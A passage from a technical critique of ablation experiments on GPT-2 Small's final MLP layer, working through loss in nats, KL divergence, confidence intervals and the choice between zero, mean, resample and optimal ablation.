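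Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The model sees four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. For each of the model's 144 heads, Huang measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell with the hook in the right place and with it in the wrong place. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the five heads that seemed most important did not overlap between versions. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001.

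The wrong version ran without an error and produced a ranking of heads, so a researcher would not have noticed the problem from the output.

Zeroing a whole MLP layer avoids this mistake because the hook removes the entire output, so mixing doesn't matter. The mistake can return when someone tries to remove single neurons, because the layer's output has only 768 entries for 3,072 neurons. A hook that tries to zero entry 2123 of the output will normally fail with an error, since that entry doesn't exist. For the consensus neuron N2, the same hook would run without an error and zero entry 2 of the output, which mixes contributions from all 3,072 neurons.

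Huang guards against such errors by running small tests before the experiment. The tests check that the hook zeroes the intended numbers and no others, and that removing the hook restores the original output.

The last layer allows a further test of the ablation. Zeroing the MLP output at the 0/7 positions in layer 11 should leave the losses at all other positions the same as in the intact run, apart from tiny rounding differences. If those losses differ by more than that, the hook has changed something it shouldn't have.

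## What a change in perplexity measures

Each percentage rise in perplexity in Balogh's ablation table corresponds to a fixed difference in mean loss. It is usually better to compare groups by loss, in nats, because losses, unlike perplexities, add up across tokens.

### From percentages to nats

Write L for a group's mean loss in the intact model and L′ for its mean loss with the layer's output at zero. Since perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, the ratio of the two perplexities is exp(L′) / exp(L), which equals exp(L′ − L). If perplexity rises by a fraction r, this ratio is 1 + r, and therefore

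L′ − L = ln(1 + r)

The 43.3% rise in perplexity at 0/7 is an increase in loss of ln 1.433, or 0.360 nats. The 10.1% rise at 7/7 is an increase of ln 1.101, or 0.096 nats. The increase in loss at 0/7 is therefore 3.7 times the increase at 7/7. Balogh divides the percentages instead and gets a ratio of more than 4.

The two ratios are close because percentages and nats are nearly equal for small changes, but they differ greatly when the damage is large. When Qin and colleagues removed five neurons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the damage was 11.8 nats, or roughly 14 million per cent. They define damage as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of perplexities, so one of their units is a tenfold rise, or 2.303 nats. They call a set of neurons critical if removing it does at least one unit of damage. On that scale, the damage at 0/7 is 0.16.

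Subtracting one perplexity from the other reverses the order of the groups. Perplexity rises by 2.3 points at 0/7 (from 5.4 to 7.7) and by 4.0 points at 7/7 (from 39.5 to 43.5), because the 7/7 group starts from a perplexity about seven times higher. If the loss rose by 0.1 nats per token in both groups, perplexity would rise by 0.6 points at 0/7 and by 4.2 points at 7/7.

*TensorSLM* (2025), a paper on compressing the embedding tables of small language models, uses the change in log perplexity because raw perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, which makes it awkward to compare with a quantity that grows linearly, such as the compression ratio.

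Perplexity changes in points are fine for comparing one model with published results on the same text, but they are a poor way to compare groups of tokens that differ in difficulty. Percentage changes are safe for comparing such groups, as long as nobody adds or averages them.

One could also divide the added loss by the group's original loss. The added 0.360 nats at 0/7 are 21% of that group's original loss, and the added 0.096 nats at 7/7 are 2.6%, a ratio of about 8. This measures the damage relative to the model's existing error, so it makes damage look larger in groups that were easy to predict. Group 0/7 ranks above 7/7 in nats, in percentages and relative to the original loss, but "four times as much" holds on only one of these scales.

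### Where the added loss falls

Each level's total damage is its added loss multiplied by its number of positions. The shares below are calculated from the percentages and counts in Balogh's March table.

| Consensus level | Added loss per token (nats) | Share of positions | Share of total added loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0/7 | 0.360 | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| 1/7 | 0.282 | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| 2/7 | 0.275 | 3.8% | 6.7% |
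| 3/7 | 0.237 | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| 4/7 | 0.175 | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| 5/7 | 0.162 | 19.1% | 19.8% |
| 6/7 | 0.137 | 29.2% | 25.6% |
| 7/7 | 0.096 | 25.9% | 15.9% |

The damage across all levels totals about 78,000 nats. Dividing by the 499,224 positions gives 0.156 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by exp(0.156) = 1.169. This is the overall rise of 16.9% in Balogh.

The 0/7 tokens have the largest added loss per token, but there are so few of them that they account for only about 5% of the total. Levels 5/7 to 7/7 contain 74% of the positions and account for about 61% of the added loss. Most of the layer's benefit to GPT-2's perplexity therefore comes at tokens where most of the consensus neurons are firing. This is hard to reconcile with Balogh's picture of a layer whose useful work happens when consensus breaks down.

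### How a helpful layer can lower the average probability

Removing the layer raises perplexity at every consensus level, so by this measure the layer improves predictions even at full consensus. But Balogh calls it "mildly counterproductive" at full consensus, and in the sequel he proposes skipping it there. He bases this on a different measure, the average probability the model gives to the true next token.

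| Consensus level | March: average probability with the layer, divided by average without it | April: change in average probability due to the layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0/7 | 1.15 | +0.187 |
| 1/7 | 1.08 | +0.094 |
| 2/7 | 1.05 | +0.045 |
| 3/7 | 1.03 | +0.030 |
| 4/7 | 0.97 | +0.014 |
| 5/7 | 0.94 | −0.004 |
| 6/7 | 0.90 | −0.014 |
| 7/7 | 0.85 | −0.020 |

Balogh doesn't give a formula for the March figure, which he calls a "boost." A value of 0.85 is possible only if he averaged the probabilities first and then divided, or did something similar. It can't be the average of each token's own ratio, because an average of positive numbers is never below their geometric mean, and the geometric mean of those ratios at 7/7 is the ratio of the perplexities, 1.10.

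Two tokens are enough to show how the average probability can fall while perplexity improves.

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the first true token | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the second true token | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Mean probability | 0.4505 | 0.405 |
| Mean loss (nats) | 3.507 | 2.414 |
| Perplexity | 33.3 | 11.2 |

The layer lowers the first token's probability by 0.1 and raises the second's by only 0.009, so the mean probability falls. Loss rises by 0.118 nats on the first token but falls by 2.303 on the second, because loss depends on ratios and the second token has become ten times as likely. If this pattern is common at 7/7, with the layer making some likely correct tokens slightly less likely and some very unlikely ones many times more likely, then Balogh's two results are compatible.

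The mean probability is the chance that a token drawn at random from the model's own distribution matches the real one, but it rewards overconfidence. Suppose that in some context the next word is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities scores 0.52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that puts everything on A scores 0.6, even though it gives B a probability of zero. The second model's mean loss is infinite, while the accurate probabilities give the lowest possible mean loss. Mean loss is also what OpenAI trained GPT-2 to minimise.

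The average of the April column, weighted by the number of tokens at each level, is −0.010. By the mean-probability test, deleting the layer everywhere would therefore improve the model, but doing so raised perplexity by 16.9% in March.

Other measures also give conflicting results. In April, Balogh found that at 7/7 the layer moved the true token into first place at 7,674 positions and out of it at 3,530. This raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, even though the mean probability in that group fell by 0.020. In March, the true token's average rank worsened by 4.9 places at 7/7 but improved by 13.4 places at 6/7, where the mean probability had already fallen. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so an average rank depends heavily on a few true tokens that the model ranks in the thousands.

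Accuracy also misses some effects of ablation, because it changes only when the top prediction does. Huang found that GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the four-word copying task right with a mean log-probability of −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.44 for the correct word. On simple addition, it got 0% right with a mean log-probability of −7.44. Ablation could make the correct sums much less likely without changing the accuracy, but the mean log-probability would fall.

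Balogh treats the level at which the sign changes as a meaningful boundary. It lies between 3/7 and 4/7 in March and between 4/7 and 5/7 in April. The April intervals on either side of it are narrow (+0.011 to +0.016 at 4/7 and −0.006 to −0.003 at 5/7). The two crossovers are a level apart, and "4/7" doesn't refer to the same tokens in both papers, although the sequel describes its crossover as matching the earlier one. On the loss scale, March has no crossover, because every level gets worse without the layer.

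### Skipping the layer at high consensus

Balogh's proposal follows from the mean-probability result. In March, he suggested reading the consensus neurons and skipping the MLP layer at "consensus tokens". In April, he estimated that skipping the layer at full consensus would save computation on about 40% of tokens and improve the predictions at those tokens. He left measuring the effect on perplexity to future work.

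For the March definition, his ablation table already shows the effect of skipping the layer, because setting the layer's output to zero is the same as skipping it. Skipping the last layer at the 7/7 tokens changes nothing at other positions, so the average loss over the whole text would rise by 0.096 nats times the group's 25.9% share, or 0.025 nats. Perplexity would rise by 2.5%, from 32.3 to about 33.1. Skipping the layer wherever the March ratio is below 1, from 4/7 upwards, would affect 85% of tokens and raise overall perplexity by about 12%.

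The layer holds 4.7 million of the model's roughly 124 million weights, so skipping it at a quarter of tokens removes only about 1% of the multiplications. Whether that is worth a 2.5% rise in perplexity depends on the use, but the rise is a drawback, and Balogh presented it as a benefit. The April definition puts more tokens at 7/7, and he hasn't published perplexities by level for it, so the rise in perplexity under that definition is unknown.

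A more promising version replaces the layer's output with an approximation that takes less compute. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh trained a small classifier to choose between GPT-2 Medium's full MLP layer and a fitted linear map at each position. He trained it on the rise in loss at each position, which is the right target for protecting perplexity. The classifier sent between 25% and 56% of positions to the linear map, depending on the layer, and perplexity rose by less than 1%.

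Using the linear map at every token raised GPT-2 Medium's perplexity by 1.6% in the least affected layer and 12.3% in the last layer, so the last layer is an unpromising place to save computation.

### What KL divergence adds

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution before and after the ablation. If p(v) is the intact model's probability for token v and q(v) is its probability without the layer, then at one position

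KL = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, whether the change made the prediction better or worse.

Balogh reports a mean KL divergence of 0.414 nats at 0/7 and 0.212 at 7/7. He calls the decline monotonic, which is nearly right, although the lowest value is 0.206 at 6/7. The layer therefore changes the model's predictions about half as much at 7/7 as at 0/7, while its effect on loss is only about a quarter as large.

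Two papers explain how a model's predictions can change while its perplexity does not. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that computes a nearly optimal answer, then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. Removing the noise gives a positive KL divergence but no change in loss. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressing models seemed to add roughly symmetric noise to each token's log-probability, which cancels out of perplexity. The paper recommends reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity.

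The order of p and q matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) weights by the original model's probabilities, as in the formula above, because it studies how compression affects that model's decisions. It also relates KL divergence to how often the top prediction changes, but only up to 0.05 nats, well below all of Balogh's values. Balogh doesn't state which order he used. If he used the same one, his figures allow a further comparison.

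If the intact model's probabilities matched how often each token really comes next, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence, because both would be the average of ln(p/q) with the same weights. At 0/7, the two are close, with a rise in loss of 0.360 nats and a KL divergence of 0.414. At 7/7, the loss rises by 0.096 nats and the KL divergence is 0.212, so removing the layer raises the loss less than half as much as it would if the intact model's probabilities were accurate.

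This gives some support to Balogh's sense that the layer overdoes things at full consensus. Imagine blending the model's scores with and without the layer, with a weight of α on the intact scores and 1 − α on the others. At α = 1, which is the intact model, the slope of the mean loss with respect to α is

KL − (L′ − L) = 0.212 − 0.096 = 0.116

A positive slope means that lowering α slightly below 1 would reduce the loss. So at 7/7, a slightly weaker version of the layer's change should predict better than the full change, although removing the change predicts worse than either. The slope is also positive at the other levels, but smaller, between 0.04 and 0.07. If Balogh's KL figures use the direction assumed here, they support scaling the layer's change down slightly, most of all at full consensus, but not removing it.

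I would not conclude much about why this happens without more data. GPT-2's developers kept Wikipedia out of its training text, so its probabilities may be somewhat inaccurate on WikiText-103 for reasons unrelated to the consensus neurons.

### When a few tokens dominate the mean

A mean increase of 0.360 nats could come from slightly worse predictions on thousands of tokens or much worse predictions on a few hundred. Balogh's table doesn't show which happened. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, that token adds 13.8 nats to the total loss, as much as 138 tokens at 0.1 nats each.

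*When Mean CE Fails* (2026) warns that a heavy tail of high-loss tokens can dominate the mean cross-entropy (CE) loss, and recommends reporting percentiles as well. The median shows the loss at a typical token, and the 95th percentile shows how high the loss gets in the tail. For an ablation study, the natural quantities to report are percentiles of the change in loss at each token and the share of tokens whose loss falls.

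These changes can be very uneven across tokens. In the companion study of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh replaced layer 12's MLP with a linear map, and the median change in loss was 0.003 nats while the 95th percentile was 0.45. The 5% of tokens with the largest increases therefore added at least 0.0225 nats to the mean, more than seven times the median. Zeroing the last layer of GPT-2 Small is a different intervention, but the changes there are probably uneven too.

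Heavy tails also make averages over small samples unreliable, which bears on his conclusion that the need for nonlinear processing isn't a property of the word. He listed 221 tokens whose loss rose by more than 0.05 nats on average over at least ten occurrences, then looked for them in different Wikipedia text. He found 149 of them, but the average rise was still above 0.05 nats for only 47, and the correlation between the old and new averages was 0.041.

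That may well be true, but an average over ten heavy-tailed values can be high because of a single large one, and choosing words for their high averages favours such cases. Some of the listed words would have failed to replicate even if every word had a stable average. A fairer test would compare the correlation with the one between two random halves of the original text.

KL divergence has less of this problem. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that it needs fewer samples than loss on true tokens, especially where many continuations are plausible, because it uses the whole predicted distribution and doesn't depend on which continuation the writer chose.

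### Putting intervals on the perplexity figures

Balogh gives no confidence intervals for the perplexity rises in the March paper. Resampling individual tokens, as he did for N2123's firing rates, would probably produce intervals that are too narrow, because it assumes that tokens are independent. Tokens from one article share a topic, names and a style, so if the layer helps predict an unusual surname once, it will probably help when that surname appears again.

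Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analyzed the same problem for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. For Anthropic models on the reading test DROP, the standard error that accounted for grouping was 3.05 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10 times the naive one, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

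Miller's formula carries over to ablation. Let d be the change in loss at one position, d̄ the mean change for the group of tokens, and n the number of positions in the group. For each sequence c, add up d − d̄ over the group's positions in that sequence, and call the total D_c. Then

standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ D_c² )

If the changes within a sequence are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel inside each D_c, and the result is close to the naive standard error. If the changes are positively correlated, D_c is large and the standard error grows.

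The correction matters more for large groups. Balogh's 488 sequences each contain an average of 23 positions at 0/7 and 265 at 7/7. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 between changes in the same sequence, the true standard error would be about 1.5 times the naive one at 0/7 and 3.8 times at 7/7.

Working with d, the change at each position, also makes the comparison more precise. Losses vary widely from token to token, but a token that is hard for the intact model is usually hard for the ablated one, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty. If losses had a standard deviation of 3 nats in both runs and a correlation of 0.95, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.95 nats. Treating the runs as unrelated would give 4.2 nats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this kind of pairing lets controlled experiments detect effects several times smaller than they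 could without it.

Resampling whole sequences handles all of this without a formula. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) does the equivalent for a model of people's careers: it draws individuals at random with replacement, keeps every yearly record belonging to each, and recalculates the perplexity each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, and cites work by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small. For Balogh's experiment, the steps would be:

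1. Save the level and both losses at every position, along with the sequence it belongs to.
2. Draw 488 sequences at random with replacement.
3. Pool their positions by level and compute each level's mean change in loss.
4. Record the differences between levels as well, since all the levels come from the same sequences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and take the middle 95% of each result.

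This requires no further runs of the model. Wikipedia articles are often longer than 1,024 tokens, so neighbouring sequences may come from the same article. Resampling whole articles would therefore be safer still.

In the sequel, Balogh did resample whole sequences. His interval for the change in mean probability at 0/7 runs from +0.145 to +0.231, which is wide because that group has only 206 tokens. He also gives perplexity intervals for removing small sets of neurons, but not for removing the whole layer at each level.

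Proper intervals would probably not overturn the main March result. If the change in loss had a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error at 0/7 would be around 0.01 to 0.02 nats, while the gap between 0/7 and 7/7 is 0.26 nats. The smaller steps are less certain. Levels 1/7 and 2/7 differ by only 0.008 nats, which is less than the standard error of their difference even if every token were independent. Balogh's claim that the damage falls at every step depends on the order of these two levels, which another sample of Wikipedia could easily reverse.

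## Zero, mean and other replacement values

Balogh's ablation table compares the intact model with one in which layer 11 adds nothing to the residual stream. Replacing the layer's output with a vector other than zero can cause a different amount of damage for the same tokens.

| What replaces the output at a token | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | How much worse are predictions if the layer adds nothing? |
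| The layer's average output over all tokens | How much worse are they if it adds the same typical vector everywhere? |
| Its average output over tokens at the same consensus level | How much worse are they if only the differences within a level disappear? |
| Its output at a randomly chosen token | How much worse are they if the output is realistic but unrelated to the token? |
| The constant vector that gives the lowest loss | How well can the model do with no information from the layer about the token? |
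| A fitted linear function of the layer's input | How much worse are predictions without the layer's nonlinearity? |

### The mean and the deviation

Let μ be the average of the layer's output m_t over a reference set of tokens, and d_t the difference between the two:

m_t = μ + d_t

The vector μ is the same at every token, and everything that depends on the input is in d_t. With r_t, as before, for the residual stream without the layer's output, the final LayerNorm receives

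intact: r_t + μ + d_t

mean ablation: r_t + μ

zero ablation: r_t

Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes the constant too. The damage from zero ablation therefore has two parts:

L_zero − L_intact = (L_mean − L_intact) + (L_zero − L_mean)

The first bracket is the increase in loss from removing the deviation, and the second is the further increase from removing the constant. Either can be negative. Their sizes also depend on the order of removal, because loss doesn't change in proportion to the vector.

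The output is a sum over neurons, so μ is the sum of each neuron's average activation times its output vector, plus the bias b_out. Neurons that fire on most tokens, such as the seven consensus neurons, contribute steadily to μ. Unless these contributions cancel, μ is not zero, and part of the damage in Balogh's table comes from removing this constant.

His figures don't show how large that part is. The norm of an average can't exceed the average of the norms, so the output norms he gives by consensus level imply that μ has a norm of at most about 86. The norm would be near 86 if the outputs all pointed in nearly the same direction, and near zero if their directions varied widely.

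Zero has no special status inside the network. Suppose someone subtracts μ from the layer's output bias and adds it back as a separate constant just before the final LayerNorm. The edited model makes the same predictions as GPT-2 Small, but zeroing its MLP output leaves r_t + μ, which is the result of mean ablation on the original. Zero ablation can therefore give different scores to two models with identical predictions, depending on where they store a constant, while mean ablation gives them the same score.

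Removing a constant vector can also damage some token groups more than others. Suppose μ raises the score of the true next token by 1, relative to all other tokens, at two positions. If the intact model gives that token a probability of 0.5 at the first position, removing μ lowers it to 0.27 and adds 0.62 nats of loss. If the probability at the second position is 0.99, removing μ lowers it to 0.973 and adds only 0.017 nats, about 36 times less. So a steady rise in damage from 7/7 to 0/7 does not by itself show that the layer does different work at different levels.

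μ probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. The average output norm at 0/7 is 194.1, and μ accounts for at most 86 of that, so the deviations there have an average norm of at least 108. Losing vectors that large probably matters, although we can't tell how much from a norm.

### One average or eight

Mean ablation has a side effect for neurons that are usually on. For example, a neuron with an activation of 1 at 80% of tokens and 0 at the rest has a mean activation of 0.8.

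| | Where it fires | Where it is silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 1 | 0 |
| Change when set to zero | −1 | 0 |
| Change when set to its mean | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Setting this neuron to zero has no effect on tokens where it is already inactive, while setting it to its mean has its largest effect on those tokens. Replacing the whole layer's output with μ causes the same problem, because it adds the consensus neurons' average contributions to tokens in the 0/7 group, where those neurons contribute little.

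Another problem with using the overall mean μ at 0/7 is that most tokens are at levels 5/7 to 7/7, so μ mostly reflects what the layer does at high consensus. Inserting μ at 0/7 removes information about the token and supplies an output typical of a very different group, and either could cause a large loss.

A separate mean for each level avoids this. With μ_k for the average output at level k, the output has three parts:

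m_t = μ + (μ_k − μ) + (m_t − μ_k)

Replacing the output with μ removes the last two parts, while replacing it with μ_k removes only the last part, the variation among tokens at the same level.

The difference between the two results shows how much of the layer's useful output one could reproduce from the consensus level alone, which zero ablation can't show by itself. If μ_k restored most of the lost accuracy at 0/7, the layer's useful output would be nearly the same at all those tokens, and the consensus level would almost determine it. If μ_k restored little, the useful output would vary among 0/7 tokens, and the level would indicate only that the layer matters there.

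Any reasonable way of dividing tokens into eight groups would probably recover some of the performance lost to ablation, so a fair test would also need group means for other divisions with the same group sizes. The means should come from separate text, so that no token contributes to its own replacement.

### A random output and the best constant

Resample ablation replaces m_t with m_s, the layer's output at a randomly chosen token s. Every replacement is then a real output of the layer, which the mean may not be and zero almost certainly is not. But the replacement carries information about the wrong token. If s comes before "York" and t comes before "Paris", it may push the model towards predicting "York".

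In the last layer, resampling should usually do more damage than mean ablation. The loss is a convex function of the scores, so the loss at the average of several sets of scores is never higher than the average of their losses. If the final LayerNorm divided by the same number each time, the scores would depend linearly on the replacement, and resampling would do at least as much damage on average as using μ. The divisor varies somewhat, so this is a strong tendency rather than a guarantee.

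Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* defines it as

a* = the vector a that minimises the average loss when a replaces the component's output

The paper divides the harm from a replacement into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm from giving later parts of the network a misleading value, which may make them treat the input as a different one or respond in a way they never did in training. Every constant deletes all the information the component carried about the input, so constants differ only in how much spoofing they cause, and a* causes the least.

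No other uninformative replacement does less damage on average than a*. A random replacement that doesn't depend on the input is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is an average of the damage from each constant, and no constant does less damage than a*. This applies to zero, mean and resample ablation.

The paper compared these methods on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component (an attention head or an MLP layer), the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. The methods also ranked components differently. The reference ranking came from replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for the best constant,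 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

Multiplying the damage Balogh reports by 11.1% would be a mistake. The sentences used to get the 11.1% figure were very similar, so a single replacement value could supply much of the information they shared. It couldn't do as well on varied Wikipedia text. Most of the components tested also have many later layers that a misleading value can disturb, whereas layer 11 has none.

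The term "spoofing" also covers cases where nothing has misled the model in the ordinary sense. If layer 11 always adds a useful constant, such as one that makes common words more likely, zero ablation removes it and the loss rises. Under the paper's division this counts as spoofing, because the constant carried no information about the token.

Finding a* for layer 11 would take little compute, because there are only 768 numbers to adjust and no trial requires rerunning the whole model. The paper starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. It measures loss against the intact model's predictions, so the damage can't be negative. To compare with Balogh's perplexities, one would measure loss on the true next tokens instead, and then replacing the layer's output with a constant could improve the predictions.

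### Replacing the layer with a linear map

A constant ignores the token altogether. A linear map keeps part of the layer's response to it. Balogh fitted the maps in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* so that the average input gives the average output. With x̄ for the average input, this divides the layer's output into

m_t = μ + W(x_t − x̄) + δ_t

Linear replacement removes only δ_t, the remainder that Balogh used to sort tokens in GPT-2 Small. Zero ablation therefore preserves the least of the layer, mean ablation preserves more, and linear replacement preserves the most.

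He fitted each map on 10,000 tokens and measured perplexity on other text, replacing one layer at a time. The table gives the rise in perplexity at the least and most affected layers he tested in each model. Pythia is a family of open models whose design differs somewhat from GPT-2's.

| Model | Least affected layer | Most affected layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | Layer 8: 1.6% | Layer 23: 12.3% |
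| GPT-2 Large | Layer 5: 0.38% | Layer 31: 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | Layer 5: 8.6% | Layer 2: 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | Layer 12: 3.1% | Layer 6: 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | Layer 6: 7.4% | Layer 2: 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Layer 10: 1.9% | Layer 0: 513.2% |

Replacing the MLP in layer 23, the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, with a linear map increases loss by 0.116 nats, about seven times the 0.016 at layer 8. A small increase doesn't mean that a layer is dispensable, since the linear map may itself contribute a lot to the model's predictions. Zeroing layer 8 could increase perplexity by far more than the 1.6% seen with the linear map.

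The 12.3% rise from a linear last layer and the 16.9% rise from zeroing the last layer of GPT-2 Small come from different models, so they don't show that most of that layer's value lies in its nonlinearity. The effect of making the last layer linear varies even within the GPT-2 family. Balogh writes that the pattern of large perplexity rises at the first and last layers "replicates exactly across model sizes", yet in GPT-2 Large a linear first layer raises perplexity by only 1.77%, and no layer, including the last, raises it by more than 3.7%. Measuring both replacements on GPT-2 Small would settle the question.

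The fitted maps are probably not the best possible. In GPT-2 Medium, each output entry depends on 1,025 fitted numbers, and with 10,000 tokens, by ordinary regression theory, estimation error should add roughly a tenth to the squared error on new text. Balogh also chose the maps to minimise squared error rather than next-token loss. A map trained on that loss could increase it less, just as the best constant increases it less than the mean does.

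For paragraph breaks in GPT-2 Small, Balogh also tried a cubic function of layer 11's input, which explained 45% of the variation in the remainder left by the linear map. Using the cubic prediction as the layer's output lowered perplexity by 0.1%, which he treats as within noise. On the most nonlinear tokens in general, polynomials explained at most 26% of the variation.

### Evidence that the choice matters

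*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2025) compares zero and mean ablation in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, it uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, to find the 1% of residual-stream entries whose activation differs most between the two kinds of sentence. It then ablates those entries and measures how often the model still prefers the grammatical sentence.

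The damage from the two methods was almost perfectly correlated across phenomena in five models (0.988 to 0.999), but the correlation was only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, a much larger relative of GPT-2 Small. Kryvosheieva and colleagues connect the difference to average activations, which were close to zero in the five models but often clearly nonzero in GPT2-XL.

The choice also affected their comparison with randomly chosen entries.

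| | Chosen entries | Random entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average drop in accuracy, zero ablation | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| Average drop in accuracy, mean ablation | 7.88% | 5.82% |

The chosen entries did 4.5 times as much damage as random ones with zero ablation, but only 1.4 times as much with mean ablation. The damage from the chosen entries hardly changed, but the evidence that they were special became much weaker. Balogh's result is also a comparison between groups, so it too could be sensitive to the choice of replacement value.

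It is unclear from the description whether this experiment replaced each entry with its own average or replaced all entries with a single average taken over every entry and layer. A single average would be close to zero in most models, and the high correlations would then be little evidence about mean ablation in the usual sense. In either case, the experiment altered the residual stream directly, not an MLP layer's output.

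Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found closer agreement between zero and mean ablation. They studied circuits, the sets of components that seem to matter most for a task, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They call zero an arbitrary value, so they repeated their main experiments with mean ablation. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons. Their conclusions held under both methods.

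Some of that agreement may come from the size of the interventions. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical circuit for addition contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers, and a model that loses nearly all its MLP layers will fail whatever replaces them. The results for individual neurons are closer to Balogh's subject, and some of those did change with the replacement value. The extra damage from ablating one set of neuron circuits, compared with random neurons, fell from 0.49 to 0.36 of the model's original accuracy in one of the two Llama models and from 0.48 to 0.39 in the other.

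Li and Subramani didn't test a GPT-2 model, and GPT2-XL showed the weakest agreement in the other study. The existing evidence is therefore not a good reason to assume that mean ablation would preserve Balogh's ordering of the levels, though it might well do so.

### States the network never meets

A replacement value can put the network into a state it never reached in training. Layer 11's output has an average norm of at least 70 at every consensus level, so zero is far from its usual outputs. The mean may also be unusual, because an average of many vectors need not resemble any of them. Worse predictions could therefore come from the unusual state as well as from the missing information.

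*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows how easily an intervention can produce a state outside a network's normal range. Suppose the normal states fill a circle of radius 1, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). Both points are normal, but the result, (1, 1), lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. The paper also measures three common interventions on real models, and each moved the network's states away from their natural distribution.

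Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network. At layer 11, for example, adding the same number to every entry of a replacement vector doesn't change the output, because the final LayerNorm subtracts the average entry. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates pathways that normal inputs never use, or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't detect. Whether it undermines a result depends on what the researcher claims.

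The danger grows with the number of layers that follow. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 with a linear map raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. Replacing all 12 raised it by 246%, whereas compounding the individual effects would give at most 34%. The experiments may have used different text, but a gap this wide suggests that small errors accumulate as each layer receives inputs further from those it normally gets.

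No neurons or attention heads come after layer 11, so ablating it can't activate a hidden pathway. It can still change the scale in the final LayerNorm or expose an effect that the layer normally cancels. For example, earlier layers might always make repeating a recent word too likely, and layer 11 might subtract a fixed correction. Zero ablation would remove that correction, while mean ablation would keep it.

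Measuring how unusual a model's state is may not reveal whether a result is misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models, including GPT-2 Small. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had depended on a hidden pathway to produce the expected answer.

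Several detectors were scored by how often each gave a misleading success a higher value than a genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes were, if anything, closer to normal than the genuine ones.

A better detector forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. It scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

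Liu and Chen studied interventions meant to produce a particular answer, so these scores don't apply directly to ablations. Still, they suggest that replacing zero with a vector closer to the layer's normal outputs won't necessarily make an experiment more trustworthy. In an earlier layer, a realistic output from the wrong token could distort the rest of the network's computation more than zero does.

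The main reply to the objection is that zero ablation measures how much the trained network depends on the layer being present, so the unusual state is the one of interest. Removing the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small at 0/7 tokens raises the loss by 0.360 nats, whether or not such a state ever occurred in training.

This reply doesn't apply to claims about what the layer computes from each token, because the 0.360 nats may come partly from removing a constant. Zero is not clearly the right replacement even for Balogh's proposal to skip the layer at some tokens, because a program that skips the layer could instead add μ or μ_k, which takes 768 additions per token.

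## Effects through LayerNorm and later layers

Balogh's perplexity figures combine two effects of zeroing layer 11's MLP output. Zeroing removes what the layer added to each score, and it also changes how the final LayerNorm rescales everything else. Zeroing an earlier layer's MLP output has a third effect, because the altered residual stream changes the outputs of later attention and MLP layers.

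### How removing one output rescales the rest

For a residual stream x, the final LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = g · (x − mean(x)) / s(x) + b

where s(x) is the standard deviation of the entries, g the learned scale and b the learned shift. With r, as before, for the stream without layer 11's MLP output, and m for that output,

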